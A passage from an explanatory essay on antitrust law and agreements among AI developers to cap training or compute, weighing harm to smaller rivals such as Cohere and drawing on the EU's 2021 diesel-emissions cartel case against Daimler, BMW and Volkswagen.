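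The strength of the objection depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on all new training would preserve the six-month gap between Bellamy's institute and the leaders. A common ceiling at the leaders' present level would let the institute keep training until it caught up. Under a supply agreement, cloud providers could likewise refuse compute only for training runs above the ceiling, but they would then have to know what each customer was training.

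The leading developers may also have better motives than their critics allow. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the antitrust division, thinks they want an exemption because none of them wants to slow down alone while its rivals continue. But even sincere developers could end up with an agreement that favors them, since they would be negotiating it.

If the leaders gave up chips, a smaller developer such as Cohere could train more cheaply, but if they used the chips to serve customers instead, Cohere would face stronger competition for those customers. Courts might view the second approach more favorably because it gives consumers more AI services, at least in the short term. Competition law protects competition and does not guarantee the survival of any particular competitor. The objection that small developers are harmed is hardest to answer when a supply agreement cuts one off altogether,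 especially if some of the cloud providers own shares in its rivals.

### The European car-emissions case

European Union law also prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had colluded over systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The companies had legitimately worked together on the technology, but they also agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and assured one another that they would not clean the exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

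AI developers who agreed on a ceiling for their models' capabilities would also be limiting technical development. They could argue that the car makers held back a technology that reduced harm, whereas a capability ceiling would hold back one that might cause it. EU law allows some restrictive agreements if they are indispensable to a benefit that consumers share and do not eliminate competition, but the developers would have to prove that their agreement met these conditions. The car makers' case is a clearer warning against agreeing not to exceed a common safety standard. Developers and cloud providers that set such a standard should make it a minimum and leave each company free to do more.
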